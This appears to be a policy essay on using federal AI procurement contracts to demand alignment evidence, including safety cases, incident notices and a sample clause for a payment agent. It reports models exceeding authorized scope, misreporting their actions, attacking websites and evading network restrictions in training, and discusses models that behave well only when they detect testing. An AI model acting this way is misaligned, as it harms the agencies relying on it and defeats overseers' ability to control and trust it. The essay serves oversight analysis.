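Developers can already measure some alignment failures. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it said the model had not met its safety and alignment standards (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model went beyond its authorized tasks without asking and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe. An agent that handles payments could do a lot of damage if it behaved this way.

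The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The lemons problem can therefore arise within a single product line. An agency that tried both this model and its predecessor might well have preferred the less aligned one, because finished work is easier to see than unauthorized steps.

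The case is of limited help to a buyer. Published accounts give no failure rates or pass mark, so another developer could release a worse model and truthfully say it met the developer's own standard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and each developer makes that trade-off for itself. The tests also caught a model that misbehaved where testers could see it, but they do not show how many models misbehave only where testers cannot see them.

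OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions and use training that rewards the correct behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. A later version might score well because it has learned either to respect its limits or to do what the tests reward. A buyer should therefore ask for results from tests that the developer did not use in training.

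OpenAI has written that the industry has not "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A contract that demanded complete alignment would require something a leading supplier does not claim to have.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

An outside evaluator can produce comparable results by putting several models through the same tests. Mint reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations. An agency could use this finding to choose between the models if the evaluator tested them with the same filters and instructions the agency would get.

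If the developer hires the evaluator, the agency faces the same problem of leniency as with Common Criteria laboratories. The developer could also meet the requirement while giving the evaluator a week instead of two months, or access to the finished model but not to the training records. A contract would have to specify how much time and what access the evaluator gets, and the agency would do better to choose and pay the evaluator itself.

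Six technology companies have already promised outside evaluation. On September 29, 2026, their executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Kumari's *US AI accord* explains that each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team, and then an independent auditor or evaluator, is to check that the monitoring works, and a board committee is to oversee the whole system.

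The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. A favorable report would mean that a company's controls work as intended, which is useful but does not establish that its model is aligned. An agency could make the promised audit binding by requiring it in the contract and asking for the report. This would cost the six companies little extra if they keep their word, and a false statement about the audit could then lead to a False Claims Act case.

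Agencies might also be able to use evidence from checks they did not commission. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before their release. Illinois's audit law and California's registry of auditors could also help federal buyers, if the audits cover the model and the use an agency is considering. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would expand incident reporting, require audits where AI systems help build new models, and override only state laws that are less strict.

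### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that other industries, including car manufacturing and health care, have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

For the payment agent, the argument might start from the claim that a misbehaving agent cannot cost the agency more than $50,000. The payment system blocks any transfer above $10,000 and any daily total above $50,000. Every evening a clerk compares the day's payments with the original orders, without relying on the agent's reports, and can switch the agent off. Each step needs its own evidence, such as a test showing that the agent cannot change the limits. If clerks miss one false invoice in ten, the argument fails because some losses would go undetected.

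These measures limit the harm an agent can do if it is misaligned, but they don't establish that it is aligned. An agency can check those limits much more easily than it can check alignment. The approach works less well where the agent's actions are hard to reverse or count, such as when it writes software that other systems depend on.

Feakins and colleagues criticize most of the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched. The usual argument, made once a model is finished, is that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also run tests, but they argue mainly from the engineering decisions that reduced each hazard during development. Without such a history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made. In one published sketch, no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of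 novel cyberattacks.

Their advice to start early is sound, but it will probably help less with AI models than with aircraft engines. An engineer can usually predict how a thicker blade changes the risk of failure, but a developer is much less able to predict how a change in training will affect behavior in untested situations. The alignment researcher Greenblatt, whom they cite, fears that writing safety cases would harm developers' reasoning and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. The danger is real when the company that writes the argument also wants to sell the product.

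A developer can make its safety case easier by narrowing the stated use or assuming that all users are honest, as the Windows 2000 evaluation did. It can also leave out the riskiest component, as LOCK's early policy left out the software that moved mail between networks. Only reviewers who know both the technology and the agency's work are likely to notice, and few agencies have them.

### Notices of incidents and changes

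A developer can know about a problem days before its customers do. For example, on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI reported the incident on September 25.

GSA's 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied, because it covers incidents that may affect government data in the model an agency has bought. Engadget reports that OpenAI has also said its agents targeted websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. For the same reason, the clause might not cover an attack on an agency's public website by a supplier's experimental agents. A notice term about alignment would have to cover related models, including those still in training.

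Such a term could penalize developers that monitor carefully, because a developer that barely monitors has little to report. The contract would therefore also need to require a minimum level of monitoring.

Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models' weights almost every week. If contracts required a notice for every update, an agency with 20 AI products would receive about 1,040 notices a year. If the contracts required notice only of material changes, the developer would decide which changes to report. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests reviewing AI systems every three or six months, with stricter controls that take effect automatically after certain incidents. Nobody has tested his framework, but a fixed review date would at least not depend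 on the developer's judgment.

Congress may not see the notices that agencies receive. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) describes an order that requires contractors to report congressional requests about their federal work and to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged.

### How much of a developer's revenue is federal?

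No known public source gives total federal spending on AI models. The published prices of general chatbots are too low to give agencies any financial influence over vendors. At $0.47 per agency, the 24 largest agencies would together have paid Google $11.28 for Gemini. Defense contracts and custom systems presumably bring vendors far more.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites the US military's annual budget of $916 billion as a source of influence over suppliers. But for an AI developer, the relevant figure is the federal share of its own sales. The table uses an invented round figure of $50 billion for a developer's annual revenue, and compares possible federal purchases with the $759.2 billion that all agencies spent on contracts in fiscal year 2023.

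| Federal purchases from the developer | Share of its revenue | Share of all federal contracting |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.1% | 0.007% |
| $500 million | 1% | 0.07% |
| $5 billion | 10% | 0.7% |

The government could become an important customer without spending much of its contracting budget, but it would have to buy far more than cheap chatbot subscriptions.

How much influence federal buyers need depends on what an alignment requirement asks for. Suppose a developer keeps 40 cents of each federal dollar as profit before the cost of complying. If tests, an outside evaluation and a safety case together cost $20 million a year, they would pay for themselves once annual federal sales reached $50 million. A requirement that delayed a new model for every customer might cost $1 billion in profit, so the developer would need $2.5 billion in federal sales to accept it willingly. On these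 assumptions, federal buyers can plausibly pay for evidence about a model, but they would struggle to change when a developer releases it.

The government's power to publicly exclude a company also gives it influence that does not depend on its spending. In the Anthropic dispute, however, it used this power to try to remove the company's restrictions.

### Can a federal requirement spread?

A federal requirement could reach beyond federal sales if contractors, states and private buyers adopted it. Contractors are the easiest to reach. In the fall of 2026, federal orders excluded the Chinese developer DeepSeek from government purchases, and contractors had to make reasonable inquiries into their supply chains (Crowell & Moring, *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI*, 2026). The civilian agencies' order also covers products developed using DeepSeek's models.

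These orders show that a federal rule can reach a supplier's suppliers, but what they require a contractor to find out is simpler than what an alignment clause would require. A contractor can usually find out which company's model is in a product, though a model derived from DeepSeek's may be harder to recognize. It has no comparable way to find out whether a subcontractor's model is aligned, so it would probably collect a signed statement and pass it on. GSA's clause already lets contractors rely partly on subcontractors' attestations, according to Legal 500.

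States and private buyers might copy a federal requirement rather than write their own. A bank that wants an agent to handle payments needs much the same evidence as a federal agency does, and a developer that already has an evaluation report can use it for both at little extra cost. No known data show that states or private buyers have copied any of the federal AI terms.

Training the base model to stay within its authorized scope would benefit everyone who uses that model, as everyone benefited when vendors put C2 features in their ordinary operating systems. But a developer can usually comply faster and more cheaply by adding a filter or stricter instructions for agencies, which does nothing for other customers. A buyer that hopes for a wider effect would therefore have to ask how the model behaves without the added safeguards.

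### Proposals to govern AI through buyers

Tomei and colleagues want procurement to work alongside insurance, auditing and investors' scrutiny, all supported by standardized disclosures. They suggest giving developers easier access to contracts if they meet specified risk benchmarks. One of their models is the FDA's 510(k) process, which clears a medical device for sale if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

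Equivalence is a modest standard, because a new model can meet it by matching an unsafe old one. But it avoids the need to define alignment in full, and GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed it. The paper's other examples are less convincing. It cites the Pentagon's CMMC as a basis for AI standards, but the department has since suspended most of the program's outside assessments. It also attributes the Apollo program's reliability to NASA's strict requirements, but NASA was paying for machines built to its own design, whereas an agency that buys a chatbot gets a product made for millions of other customers.

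Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that compliance costs can keep smaller companies out. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports the same concern about the Pentagon's guidance on buying unbiased AI, because officials could apply its broad language unevenly and deter smaller contractors. Vague terms are especially hard on small developers, which cannot afford to comply with the strictest interpretation of each one.

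Ball proposes instead to reward certified AI developers with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Certification would be voluntary, and the government would authorize several private bodies to do it. That protection could influence even a developer that sells almost nothing to the government. Ball also wants to certify the company instead of each model, since a certificate for one model would soon be out of date.

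Competing certifiers might attract developers by being lenient, as Common Criteria laboratories allegedly did. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a lax certifier's authorization, but only if it checked the certifier's work. The protection from lawsuits would also weaken one of developers' reasons to prevent misuse. It covers only misuse by customers, so a developer would presumably still be liable when an agent does harm that nobody asked for.

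### A sample clause and its weak points

The clause below is a sketch for the payment agent. No agency has adopted it.

1. The Contractor shall give the agency the results of every test it ran on the delivered model for exceeding authorized scope or misreporting its own actions, including unfavorable results.
2. An evaluator that the agency chooses and pays may repeat these tests and run others on the version the agency uses.
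3. The Contractor shall not deliver a replacement model that exceeds its scope or misreports its actions more often than the current model does on the evaluator's tests.
4. The Contractor shall report within 72 hours any incident in which this model, or another model from the same developer, evaded a restriction on its access, including during training.
5. The Contractor shall maintain a safety case showing that a failure of the model cannot cost the agency more than $50,000.
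6. These terms are material to payment.

The words "every test" in the first term are hard to apply because developers test models constantly during training. An engineer might try a few prompts, see a bad result and change the training before anyone runs a formal test. The agency would learn of undisclosed results only from an insider.

The third term would be hard to check because small differences between models are hard to detect. If the current model breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 trials and the replacement in 14, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real increase from 1 percent to 1.4 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the evaluator would need about 11,600 trials of each model. That many trials would be feasible with automated tests, but not if a person had to review each one. A replacement that is better at recognizing when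 it is being tested could also appear to be an improvement when it is not.

Contractors that build on another developer's model could not comply with the fourth term on their own, and a large developer may refuse to report its training incidents to them. The parties could also disagree about whether a failed attempt to get around a restriction counts as evading it.

The contractor and the agency share responsibility under the fifth term, because keeping losses within the $50,000 limit depends partly on the agency's clerks doing their evening check. If a loss exceeded the limit, the contractor would argue that the clerks had skipped the check, and the agency would need records of its checks to respond.

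The sixth term helps only if the agency acts on violations, which is hard once its staff depend on the agent. A low price also limits the damages. If the agency paid $1 for the model and its loss equals that price, triple damages come to $3, plus a penalty for each false claim.
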